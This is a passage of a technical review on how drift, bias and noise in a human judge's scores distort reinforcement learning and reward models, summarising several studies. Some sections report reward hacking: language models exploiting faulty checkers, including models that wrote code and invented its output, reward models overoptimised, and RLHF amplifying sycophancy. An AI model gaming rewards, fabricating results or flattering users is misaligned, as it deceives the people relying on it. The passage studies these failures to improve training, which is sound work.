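Severity enters the formula as c × T, so its effect depends on how long episodes last. In Liu and colleagues' button experiment, every episode lasted 300 steps, so a judge who added one point to every step would add 300 to every policy's total and leave their order unchanged.

Now suppose an episode ends when the arm reaches a goal. Reaching it adds 10, each step subtracts 0.5, and an episode that never reaches it stops after 30 steps.

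| | Reach the goal in 5 steps | Wander for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | −15 |
| Judge adds 1 per step | 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 | −15 + 30 = 15 |

With the lenient judge, wandering becomes the best policy. The judge scores every step correctly relative to the others, but the agent collects the bonus thirty times in the longer episode and only five times in the shorter one. The longer episode scores higher once the bonus exceeds 0.9 points a step.

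A harsh judge can have the opposite effect and reward the agent for ending the episode early. Suppose the arm can also end the episode in one step by breaking the panel, for a true total of −10.5. If the judge takes 5 points off every step, reaching the goal in five steps earns 7.5 − 25 = −17.5, while breaking the panel earns a higher total of −10.5 − 5 = −15.5.

Discounting limits the damage, because a bonus of c on every future step adds up to at most c / (1 − γ). For a learner with γ = 0, such as TAMER, a constant bonus doesn't affect the choice of action, since it raises the value of every available action equally.

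### Generous trainers and endless loops

People who train learners tend to be lenient in this sense. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their learners could not clear ten lines a game.

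Knox and Stone call the result the positive circuits problem. If a learner can return to where it started with more reward than punishment, it can repeat the loop forever. Without discounting, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Even at γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

Knox and Stone trained new learners on models of the rewards that 19 people had given in Mountain Car, using different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that never left the valley within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. These learners used a fitted model rather than raw scores, but the loop that keeps the car in the valley comes from the sign of the rewards and would also arise with raw scores.

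The original trainers had taught learners that maximised only immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with learners that also counted future reward. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid, each with one of five discount factors (γ). Success again fell as γ rose. Most people whose learners had the highest discount factors (γ of 0.99 or 1) gave more punishment than reward, and one person whose learner had γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But punishing more was not enough, because for 35 of the 42 people the rewards still contained at least one loop with a positive total.

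One remedy is to return the robot to the start whenever it reaches the goal and let the learner count the rewards that follow as a consequence of reaching it. The task then never ends, so reaching the goal no longer stops the rewards, and every policy collects the bonus at the same rate. With this change, learners at γ = 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones, and they adapted better when Knox and Stone blocked the usual path. Of the successfully trained learners, 9 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, and none of those with γ below 0.9 did.

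A bonus can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. The learners in that experiment recalculated the value of every square on the grid many times a second, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried a learner that mostly updated the squares near the robot. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original learner. They suspect that rewards raise the values of familiar squares while unvisited ones keep their starting value of zero, so the robot stays where it has already been.

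The robot arm's scale from 0 to 10 has no negative scores, so an extra step never lowers the total. If each score were a reward and pressing the button ended the episode, hovering near the button for 30 steps at 2 points each would earn 60, while a quick, clean press would earn much less. Anyone using such scores directly should keep episodes at a fixed length or use the remedy above.

### Stretching and squeezing the scale

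If the judge multiplies every score by the same positive number, every total changes in the same proportion and the best policy stays the best. This is true of a scale use of 0.5 throughout training, but halving the scores makes noise larger relative to the differences between them. The touches worth 6 and 5 now differ by half a point on average, and with noise still at 1.6 points, single scores put them in the wrong order 41 per cent of the time instead of 33. If the learner adds the judge's score to a programmed reward, such as a penalty for using energy, the penalty also counts for twice as much relative to the score.

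If a judge compresses some parts of the scale more than others, the best policy can change even when the judge ranks every clip correctly. This is because the learner maximises an average, which depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one policy always produces a clumsy touch worth 6, while another produces a clean press worth 10 half the time and a miss worth 3 the other half, for an average of 6.5. If a judge who is reluctant to give top marks scores the press 8 and the other two correctly, the second policy's average falls to 5.5 and the learner prefers the first.

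*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models distortions of this kind by dividing the range of rewards into equal intervals. A reward can move from its interval to any other, with probabilities that depend on the interval it started in. This extends the approach of Wang and colleagues to continuous rewards. The paper notes that such distortions can make a different policy optimal.

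### Errors the learner can seek out

A stable pattern of errors raises the total scores of some policies and lowers those of others, so it can easily change their ranking. For example, the speed judge described earlier scores a fast miss above a slow, nearly complete press. Averaging more of this judge's scores only makes the learner favour the miss more reliably. As the learner shifts towards fast movement, a growing share of its clips get inflated scores, so the average error rises during training even though the judge has not changed.

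Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared this kind of error with random noise under controlled conditions. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a perfect checker into which they had built particular faults. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected correct answers in one format, because the model learned to avoid the format. Faults that rewarded wrong answers did more lasting damage:

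- A checker that also accepted near misses brought learning to a halt. By about step 50 it was passing almost every wrong answer, so the model had little reason to improve.
- A checker that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" led to a plateau, with 64.3 per cent of answers correct at the end, against 85.6 per cent with a faultless checker.
- A checker that accepted anything containing "python" led to collapse, with 0.6 per cent correct.

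The percentages are those Gupta and Joshi report. The two words had such different effects because models that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic properly, while models that had learned to mention Python wrote some code and then invented its output.

Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Faults that were very rare at first still caused complete collapse. The damage depended more on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it. A word that fooled the checker only half the time did not cause collapse.

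On this reasoning, the speed judge is dangerous because an untrained arm often moves fast and the bonus is large. A judge who adds half a point for smooth movement is much less dangerous, since an arm can move smoothly and still press the button. The comparison with a faulty checker is loose, because a person may notice that the arm has started to fling itself about and change their scores, which a faulty checker cannot do. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the evidence is narrow even for checkers, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

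### How bad can a few wrong scores be?

In the worst case, scoring errors have very bad effects on an agent that learns from the scores directly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies learners whose observed rewards may be wrong in particular states. In one of its examples, a learner playing a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, and lost every race.

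A learner that doesn't know how rewards go wrong can provably do little about it. The same scores could come from a world where they equal the true rewards, or from one where the judge reverses every reward, so that each true reward is 1 minus the observed one. The learner behaves identically in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the worst case, any learner's shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

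Knowing that errors are rare is not enough either. Suppose that at most two states have wrong scores, that most states are fairly good, and that the learner can move to any state and stay there. The two errors can give the highest score to a nearly worthless state and the lowest score to the best one. A learner that trusts the scores then settles permanently in the wrong state. So does one that knows up to two scores are wrong, because it can't tell which ones. With ten such states and rewards up to 1, the loss can be 0.9 per step.

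These are worst cases, built so that the errors fall where they do the most harm. But they are more realistic than they look, because training pushes a learner towards the highest scores, and errors in its favour collect there.

Scoring errors do less harm when the learner can get scores for a state from sources other than that state. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most q sources are distorted, a majority vote of more than 2q sources gives the correct score. A single judge's sessions can serve as the sources. If at most two sessions are distorted, a vote over five would give a clip's correct score, ignoring noise. The vote would not correct for a judge's liking for speed, because that error depends on the clip and recurs in every session.

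### When severity changes during training

The formula assumed that c and k stay the same. If the arm's usual touch improves from 5 to 6 while the judge starts scoring everything 1.5 points lower, the better touch scores 4.5, and a learner that compares it with the old scores will treat it as worse.

How long a relapse lasts depends on how the learner weights old scores. For example, the learner might return to the old touch because its estimate for that touch is still 5, although the judge is now stricter and gives it only 3.5. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new score, the estimate drops below 4.5 after four tries, and the learner returns to the better touch. If it averages all its scores and already had a hundred old ones, the relapse lasts 51 tries. In either case, the learner recovers only if the judge stops getting stricter.

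Subtracting each session's average score can correct this. The table shows an early session with clips of quality 4, 5 and 6, and a late session with clips of quality 5, 6 and 7, which the judge scored 1.5 points more strictly.

| True quality | Early score | Minus session average | Late score | Minus session average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −1 | | |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | +1 | 4.5 | 0 |
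| 7 | | | 5.5 | +1 |

The scores no longer reflect the change in severity, but they no longer reflect the arm's improvement either. A touch of quality 6 gets +1 in an early session and 0 in a late one. That is fine for a learner that uses each session's scores once to adjust its current policy and then discards them, because it only needs to identify which of its present actions are better than usual. COACH assumes this kind of feedback. The scores are wrong for a learner that stores all 400 and compares them, unless the average quality of the clips was the same in every session.

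Training with automatic checkers relies on a similar trick. Gupta and Joshi note that subtracting the average within a group of answers removes a constant bonus but not a change of scale. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for scale but can also amplify noise. If the true quality of early clips has a standard deviation of 3 and the noise has one of 1.6, the scores have a standard deviation of 3.4, and the noise's is a little under half of that. Late in training, when true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, almost all of the spread is noise, and division scales it up to the same size as the early differences.

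Subtracting the average total of a session's episodes does not fix the problem in the goal task either. The totals of 12.5 and 15 become −1.25 and +1.25, so wandering still has the higher total.

### A simulated judge who gets harder to impress

Ramesh and colleagues, who found contrast effects in people, also simulated how such a judge might affect training. Their simulated judge multiplies the true reward from an Atari game by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks, either linearly or exponentially, as the learner's best score so far rises. It changes either once, halfway through training, or every two million steps, or whenever the learner sets a new record. Training lasted ten million steps, and the table gives the average game score over the last million.

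| When and how the reward shrinks | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (true reward) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Halfway, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Halfway, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every two million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every two million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every record, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
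| Every record, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline result is a fall in performance of up to 98 per cent, which matches Breakout, where the score dropped from 24.2 to 0.4 or 0.3 under an exponential reduction in the reward. The score in Pong fell proportionally further, from 15.4 to −20.3 or −6.8, when the judge changed at every record. These are the extreme cases, though, and seven of the 24 results with a shrinking reward beat the true reward. A single linear reduction halfway through beat it in all four games and doubled the score in Beam Rider.

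Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change the best policy, so it makes sense that a single mild reduction did no harm. It may have helped by making the learner's later adjustments smaller and steadier. Frequent reductions are a form of drift, and they can make a better game earn less than a worse one played earlier. For example, a 10-point game might earn its full value early on, while a 20-point game played later earns 40 per cent of its value, or 8 points. An exponential reduction may also leave almost no reward to learn from.

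Ramesh and colleagues conclude that learners do worse when the judge changes more often and when the reduction is steeper. The table supports this only loosely. In Beam Rider, the exponential judge did the least damage when it changed most often. In Pong and Space Invaders, the steeper reduction did less damage when the judge changed at every record. The table gives no range for repeated runs, and some of these differences may be chance, since a mild distortion can double the baseline.

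The simulation shows that a judge who never gets the order of two actions wrong at any one moment can still ruin training by changing the scale too often. It does not measure how much human contrast effects harm training, because nobody fitted the shrinking factor to people's ratings, and a person who becomes stricter may subtract points rather than scale every score down.

### Bad advice and bad rewards

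Other researchers have simulated unreliable trainers, but their results are easy to misread because the trainers did not give rewards. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) simulated a robot learning to wipe a table. A program supplied the reward, and a simulated trainer sometimes told the robot what to do next. With advice on a quarter of the steps, a trainer who was right 75 per cent of the time was not significantly better than no trainer. At 80 per cent the results were still much the same as without help, and at 95 per cent they were close to those with perfect advice.

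How often the trainer gave advice mattered far less. When 75 per cent of the advice was right, giving more of it slightly lowered the robot's reward. Robots that ignored most of the advice coped better with poor trainers.

A judge's scores may still be useful if fewer than 95 per cent of them are correct, because a wrong score does not force a robot to act and later scores can outweigh it. Cruz and colleagues' table-wiping robot, by contrast, acted on bad advice immediately, and one wrong move, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, could end the episode with a penalty. Advice is safer in another respect, because the robot always had a correct reward to learn from. Bad advice could waste its time but could not change what counted as success.

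*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) simulated trainers who called actions in a small Pac-Man game right or wrong. The learner used these verdicts to adjust its choice of action, and again also received the game's own reward. If C is the probability that a verdict is correct and there are two possible actions, one "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by C / (1 − C). A trainer with C = 0.8 multiplies them by 4. A trainer with C = 0.2 divides them by 4, which is just as informative, and the two were about equally useful in the simulations. A trainer with C = 0.5 is the least useful because the verdicts leave the odds unchanged.

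This works only if the learner knows C. When Yamagata and colleagues fixed C at 0.8 for every trainer, unreliable trainers severely harmed learning. Their method avoids this by estimating C during training, comparing the trainer's verdicts with what the learner has found out from the game's reward. The game's reward lets the learner tell a reversed trainer from an honest one. The robot arm's learner has no reward except the judge's scores, so it cannot tell an honest judge from a perfectly reversed one, a problem Everitt and colleagues describe.

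## What a reward model learns from an inconsistent judge

A reward model combines many scores before the policy receives a reward. This removes much of the judge's random error, but it can also turn drift in the judge's scoring into a preference that the judge never had. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### Fitting absolute scores

A common way to fit a reward model to absolute scores is to minimise the squared error:

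loss = (1/n) × Σ [score(i) − r(i)]²

Here r(i) is the model's prediction for clip i, and n is the number of clips. If several clips look the same to the model, it gives them the same prediction, and the loss is smallest when that prediction is the average of their scores.

Suppose the judge scores 25 very similar touches of the button, with noise of 1.6 points in each score. The noise in their average is only 1.6 / √25 = 0.32 points. But if the arm moved smoothly in all of them, and the judge always adds half a point for smoothness, the average is also half a point higher, and more touches would not change that. If the judge scores every kind of clip in the same mix of sessions, the predictions approach

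r(i) = average severity + average scale use × quality(i) + stable pattern(i)

The reward model no longer contains the judge's occasion noise, but the judge's stable pattern remains. That pattern is desirable if the judge's own view is the standard, but otherwise it is a lasting error.

The noise averages out only if the model predicts similar scores for similar clips. A large neural network can instead memorise individual scores and their noise, which is a real danger with only 400 scores.

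A judge who bunches scores together can also slow training, even if the clips are in the right order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a common training method slows down when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to everything. The paper also proves that some errors in the order of policies are harmless or even helpful, so correct ranking is not a complete test of a reward model.

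### Pooling the sessions

Projects often fit the reward model to scores from all sessions at once. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a language model to write summaries, fitted each new reward model to all the labels collected so far. It also warned of "labeler drift" as new people join and existing ones gain experience.

Drift in the judge's scoring is particularly harmful because the reward model's input includes the clip but not the session. Suppose the arm moves jerkily in sessions 1 to 10 and smoothly in sessions 11 to 20. The judge does not care about smoothness, but becomes 1.5 points stricter after session 10. The reward model can then learn to give smooth movement lower scores.

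| | Jerky clip, early session | Smooth clip, late session |
|---|---|---|
| Half press, quality 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Nearly full press, quality 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

The model can fit these scores perfectly by predicting the quality of the press and subtracting 1.5 points if the movement is smooth. It then penalizes smoothness only because of when the judge scored the clips. Testing the model on other scores from the same sessions would not reveal the mistake, because those scores follow the same pattern. To reveal it, the judge would have to score jerky and smooth clips in the same session.

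The drift does less damage if nothing in the clips distinguishes early sessions from late ones. The model then predicts the average of 5 and 3.5 for a half press, and the change in severity acts like extra noise. But a learner's behaviour nearly always changes during training, so the clips usually contain some clue to when they were recorded.

A judge who scores to teach the learner, rather than to rate its behaviour, creates the same problem even without drifting. MacGlashan and colleagues call their virtual dog experiment a warning for algorithms that assume feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy. A reward model fitted to pooled scores makes that assumption.

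*Pref-GUIDE* is the closest thing to a direct test of pooling. It reused scores that 50 people had given continuously, between −1 and 1, while watching learners play three visual games for five or ten minutes each. The older GUIDE method fits one model per person to all of that person's scores by minimising squared error. Pref-GUIDE instead takes windows of ten consecutive scores, each covering about five seconds, and compares every pair within a window, which gives 45 comparisons. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the range. Because it compares scores only within a window, it never compares moments far apart in time.

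With scores from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, learners trained on these comparisons clearly outperformed GUIDE's in all three games. The two methods also use different loss functions, so that result alone does not show that pooling caused the difference. But when the researchers still trained on comparisons but drew the pairs from the whole period, performance dropped noticeably. The people, scores and loss function were the same, so the drop came from which moments the method compared.

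Across all 50 people, the short windows did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, Find Treasure. The researchers attribute this to low-quality feedback. Moments a few seconds apart also tend to be similar, so a little noise can reverse their order, and a careless judge's scores may be too noisy to rank them correctly. The robot's judge faces a similar trade-off, but twenty sessions allow far more time for drift than ten minutes do.

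### What cancels in a comparison

For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability P that the judge prefers clip A to clip B, based on the difference between their total predicted rewards, R(A) and R(B). The loss is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

where n is now the number of comparisons, and y is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is large when the model was confident and the judge chose the other clip.

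Adding the same number to both totals changes nothing, because

exp(R(A) + c) / [exp(R(A) + c) + exp(R(B) + c)] = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The same thing happens to severity when both scores come from one session. Subtracting them gives

score(A) − score(B) = scale use × [quality(A) − quality(B)] + pattern(A) − pattern(B) + difference in noise

Comparisons remove the effect of severity but nothing else. The judge who favours speed still prefers a fast miss to a slow, nearly complete press, however many comparisons the project collects.

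Scale use affects how large a gap the model learns between two rewards. For the earlier pair of touches, of quality 6 and 5 with noise of 1.6 points, the better one wins about 67 per cent of the time at a scale use of 1, and the fitted model puts the rewards about 0.7 apart. At a scale use of 0.5, it wins 59 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 0.35. Noise also narrows the gap. More comparisons make the estimate of the narrowed gap more precise but do not remove the effect of noise, as they do with squared error.

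The cancellation also requires both clips to come from the same session, which is true of only 3,800 of the robot's 79,800 possible pairs. In the other pairs, the difference in the judge's severity between the two sessions remains. Using only the 3,800 pairs removes this difference but leaves no direct comparison of an early clip with a late one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine the learned reward only up to an added constant. This keeps the judge's severity out of the reward, but it also leaves the zero point undefined. If episodes can end early, the designer has to choose the constant carefully.

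### Why training enlarges a small bias

Designers often limit how far training can move a policy, particularly with language models. The learner maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from it. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. The best possible policy under this objective is

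π ∝ π₀ × exp(reward / β)

Each behaviour's starting probability is multiplied by exp(its reward / β), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The odds between two behaviours therefore change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose a smooth press and a jerky press are equally good, but the reward model scores the smooth one 0.5 higher. A model fitted to comparisons would learn this gap from a judge who chose the smooth press 62 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of a smooth press rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. In the table, the arm starts with one smooth press for every 99 jerky ones.

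| β | Odds of a smooth press multiplied by | Smooth presses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

A preference for smoothness that shows up in only 62 of 100 choices can thus determine nearly all of the arm's behaviour, because the learner is trained to maximise reward, not to match the strength of the judge's preference.

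The same calculation applies to the strained raters that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise. If strain raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer from 50 to 53 per cent, as in their invented example, an ideally fitted reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3, so a bias too small to notice in the labels can matter after training.

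Training enlarges real differences in quality by the same formula as it enlarges biases, so a bias does the most damage when the real difference is small. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias also changes little if the starting policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, unless the training is strong enough to overcome this.

The researchers studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each of many questions containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions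 where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

These reward models learned the bias even though they were trained on many people's choices, so averaging over people did not remove it. A reward model trained on one judge's choices would also learn that judge's personal biases, which averaging might have cancelled.

### Better at the task and worse at the same time

A biased reward model can pass the obvious checks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scores camera images against a written instruction. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

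| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by the success rate alone, training with Robometer appeared to be going well. But Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. Across all failures, a random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures were hopeless attempts that were easy to mark down.

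Wrong-drawer failures became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes. Its average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential formula above. When training is mild, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, so both replaced low-scoring attempts.

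They also tested this rule in advance on a task of stacking a coloured cube. The rule predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three cube arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. On a physical robot, the drawer policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before training.

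These percentages don't carry over to the robot's judge, because Robometer is not a model of one person's scores, but the rule does, because it depends only on the rewards. A judge who gives hopeless attempts a 1, fast near misses a 6 and clean presses a 10 has ranked them correctly, yet mild training on those scores can still make fast near misses more common. Luo and colleagues suggest checking for this before training starts by having someone label the starting policy's attempts by outcome, then comparing the average reward of each undesirable outcome with that of the attempts it could replace.

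### How far to trust the model

As training changes a policy, the policy produces behaviour that the judge never scored. A reward model that is accurate on the judge's clips can be badly wrong about this new behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with low error on its training data can still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one, mainly because of this change in behaviour.

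Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, the true reward followed a typical course, rising at first and later levelling off or falling, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

This decline is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model's only error is to be off by the same amount on every output, picking the output it scores highest from a larger set cannot make the results systematically worse. The damage depends on whether the errors favour particular behaviours.

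Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their simplified model, the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy, σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given task. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 400 comparisons and p = 1, the second term is 6.7, so allowing a divergence above 6.7 cannot raise the limit and gives the learner more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 16 per cent.

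The researchers tested the formula with a large reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on the number of comparisons matched the results well, even when random errors changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. These errors had no stable pattern and did not drift, so the experiment suggests that the formula works with a noisy judge, but it can't show how well it would work with one who becomes stricter as the learner improves.

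### Eight hundred translations

The best-known study to trace human inconsistency from the ratings to the trained system concerns translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked why an earlier system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping website. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

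The researchers took 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair. To measure self-consistency, the researchers repeated 200 translations for the first group and 100 pairs for the second later in the task.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
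|---|---|---|
| Average self-consistency (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation errors | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Final translation quality (BLEU) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The difference in self-consistency was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and people varied widely within each group. Putting each person's ratings on a common scale raised agreement between people from 0.23 to 0.28, which suggests that some of them had used different parts of the scale.

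Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to the ratings with the squared-error loss and another to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because 800 translations are very few, they mixed in 90,000 others that a program had scored, to keep the models from memorising the human data. The reward models' predictions correlated only weakly with the number of edits needed to correct a translation. (The correlation is negative because a good translation needs fewer edits.)

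Even so, the rewards improved translation. Before reinforcement learning, the system scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Training with the reward model raised the score to 28.1. Training directly on the 800 ratings, without that model, raised it only to 27.5.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable feedback leads to better reward models, which lead to better translations. Their results give this little support. People were, if anything, more consistent when comparing translations than when scoring them, yet comparisons produced the worse reward model and the smaller gain. The same gap appeared when a program supplied perfectly repeatable feedback (28.2 for scores and 27.8 for comparisons), so human inconsistency can't explain it.

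A more direct test used only the eight most self-consistent raters. Agreement among them was 0.51, compared with 0.28 among all sixteen, but the reward model's correlation improved slightly, from −0.22 to −0.23, and the final BLEU score stayed at 28.1.

Removing the inconsistent people probably changed so little because the reward model learned from the average of everyone's ratings, which was already reliable. The researchers had put each person's ratings on the same scale before averaging them. If everyone rated every translation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.86 for the average of all sixteen people and 0.89 for the average of the eight who remained.

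A single judge has no such average, so self-consistency could matter much more than it did here. The study also avoided the problem of pooling, because the translations came from two fixed systems and were shuffled, so the ones people saw did not get better over time.

### Tuned to an earlier round of scores

If a judge's standard changes after a system has learned that standard, later scores can misrepresent the system's progress. The 63 researchers who rated ideas for Zhang and colleagues, and whose repeat scores were only moderately reliable, also took part in a test of this.

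For each researcher, a language model generated 100 ideas, and an automatic evaluator chose six of them for the first round. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the evaluator to match people's ratings. The adjusted evaluator chose six ideas from the same 100 for the second round, and the researchers rated those too. The system that generated the ideas did not change, so this was selection by an aligned evaluator, not reinforcement learning.

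The adjustment reduced the evaluator's error on ideas held back from the fitting to 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that gave every criterion equal weight. The second set of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, on a scale from 0 to 10. But the score of the unchanged control idea, which each researcher rated in both rounds, rose by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the control idea, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.16.

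They conclude that the improvement was only apparent, but the data are too noisy to be sure. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a true gain of 0.29 is possible. The correction depends on one idea per person, and the control's rise was not statistically significant either. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas were also the same in both rounds, which left less room for a difference. Among the ideas that changed, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

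The result still shows how easily researchers could mislead themselves. Without the control idea, Zhang and colleagues would have had a well-fitted evaluator and higher ratings from the same raters, with no sign that the ratings might have risen because the raters themselves had changed.

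## Keeping one judge's scores comparable across sessions

A rise in the average score of new clips could mean that the arm has improved or that the judge has become more lenient, and scoring more new clips won't show which. To tell them apart, a project has to hold something fixed. The judge can rescore old clips, compare two clips side by side under the same standard, or follow a written rubric that makes the standard harder to change. Of these, only rescoring old clips measures how far the judge has drifted.

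### Anchor items

An anchor item is an unchanged clip that keeps coming back during training. Using anchors takes six steps:

1. Choose clips that cover the whole range of quality. Early training produces no clean presses, so someone has to steer the arm by hand to record some. The anchors should also differ in speed and smoothness, because a judge who starts to care about smoothness will rescore only some clips differently.
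2. Have the judge score every anchor before training starts, preferably more than once. The average is the anchor's reference score.
3. In each session, mix some anchors in among the new clips without telling the judge which they are.
4. Subtract each anchor's reference score from its new score, and average the differences. This is the estimated shift.
5. Subtract the shift from the scores of the session's new clips.
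6. Check that weak and strong anchors have shifted equally.

Chance can easily distort the estimate. If the judge's noise is 1.6 points and each anchor has only one earlier score, each difference has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or 2.26 points. With n anchors, the 95 per cent margin of error is

±1.96 × 2.26 / √n

Twenty anchors are enough to measure the shift in the judge's scores between sessions to within about ±1.0 point. Measuring it to within ±0.5 takes about 79 anchors, or about 40 if each reference score is an average of many earlier scores.

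Subtracting a badly measured shift can make the scores worse. Suppose the judge's severity varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Full correction replaces errors of about 0.4 with errors of about 0.5. It is better to subtract only part of the estimated shift:

fraction = variance of severity / (variance of severity + variance of the estimate's error)

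Here the fraction is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25), or 0.39, and the remaining error is about 0.3.

The last step matters because a change in scale use can leave the average untouched. Suppose the weak anchors have an average reference score of 2 and the strong ones 8, but in session 15 the judge gives them 3 and 7. The average shift is zero. To put the scores back on the old scale, one has to stretch them, using a line through the two points:

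corrected score = 1.5 × score − 2.5

This turns 3 into 2 and 7 into 8. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) uses both kinds of correction to compare scores between languages. Its shift correction uses a calibration set of 1,000 translations into English. Its stretch correction adds a second fixed point, the evaluators' scores for human translations.

Stretching the scores also multiplies their noise, here from 1.6 points to 2.4. The stretch factor is hard to estimate too. With ten weak and ten strong anchors and exact reference scores, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3. A project should therefore combine several sessions before stretching any scores.

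### Does re-anchoring work?

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Chatbot Arena, where voters became harsher towards AI models that had not changed. They used eighteen such models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the votes on the model's own pairs.

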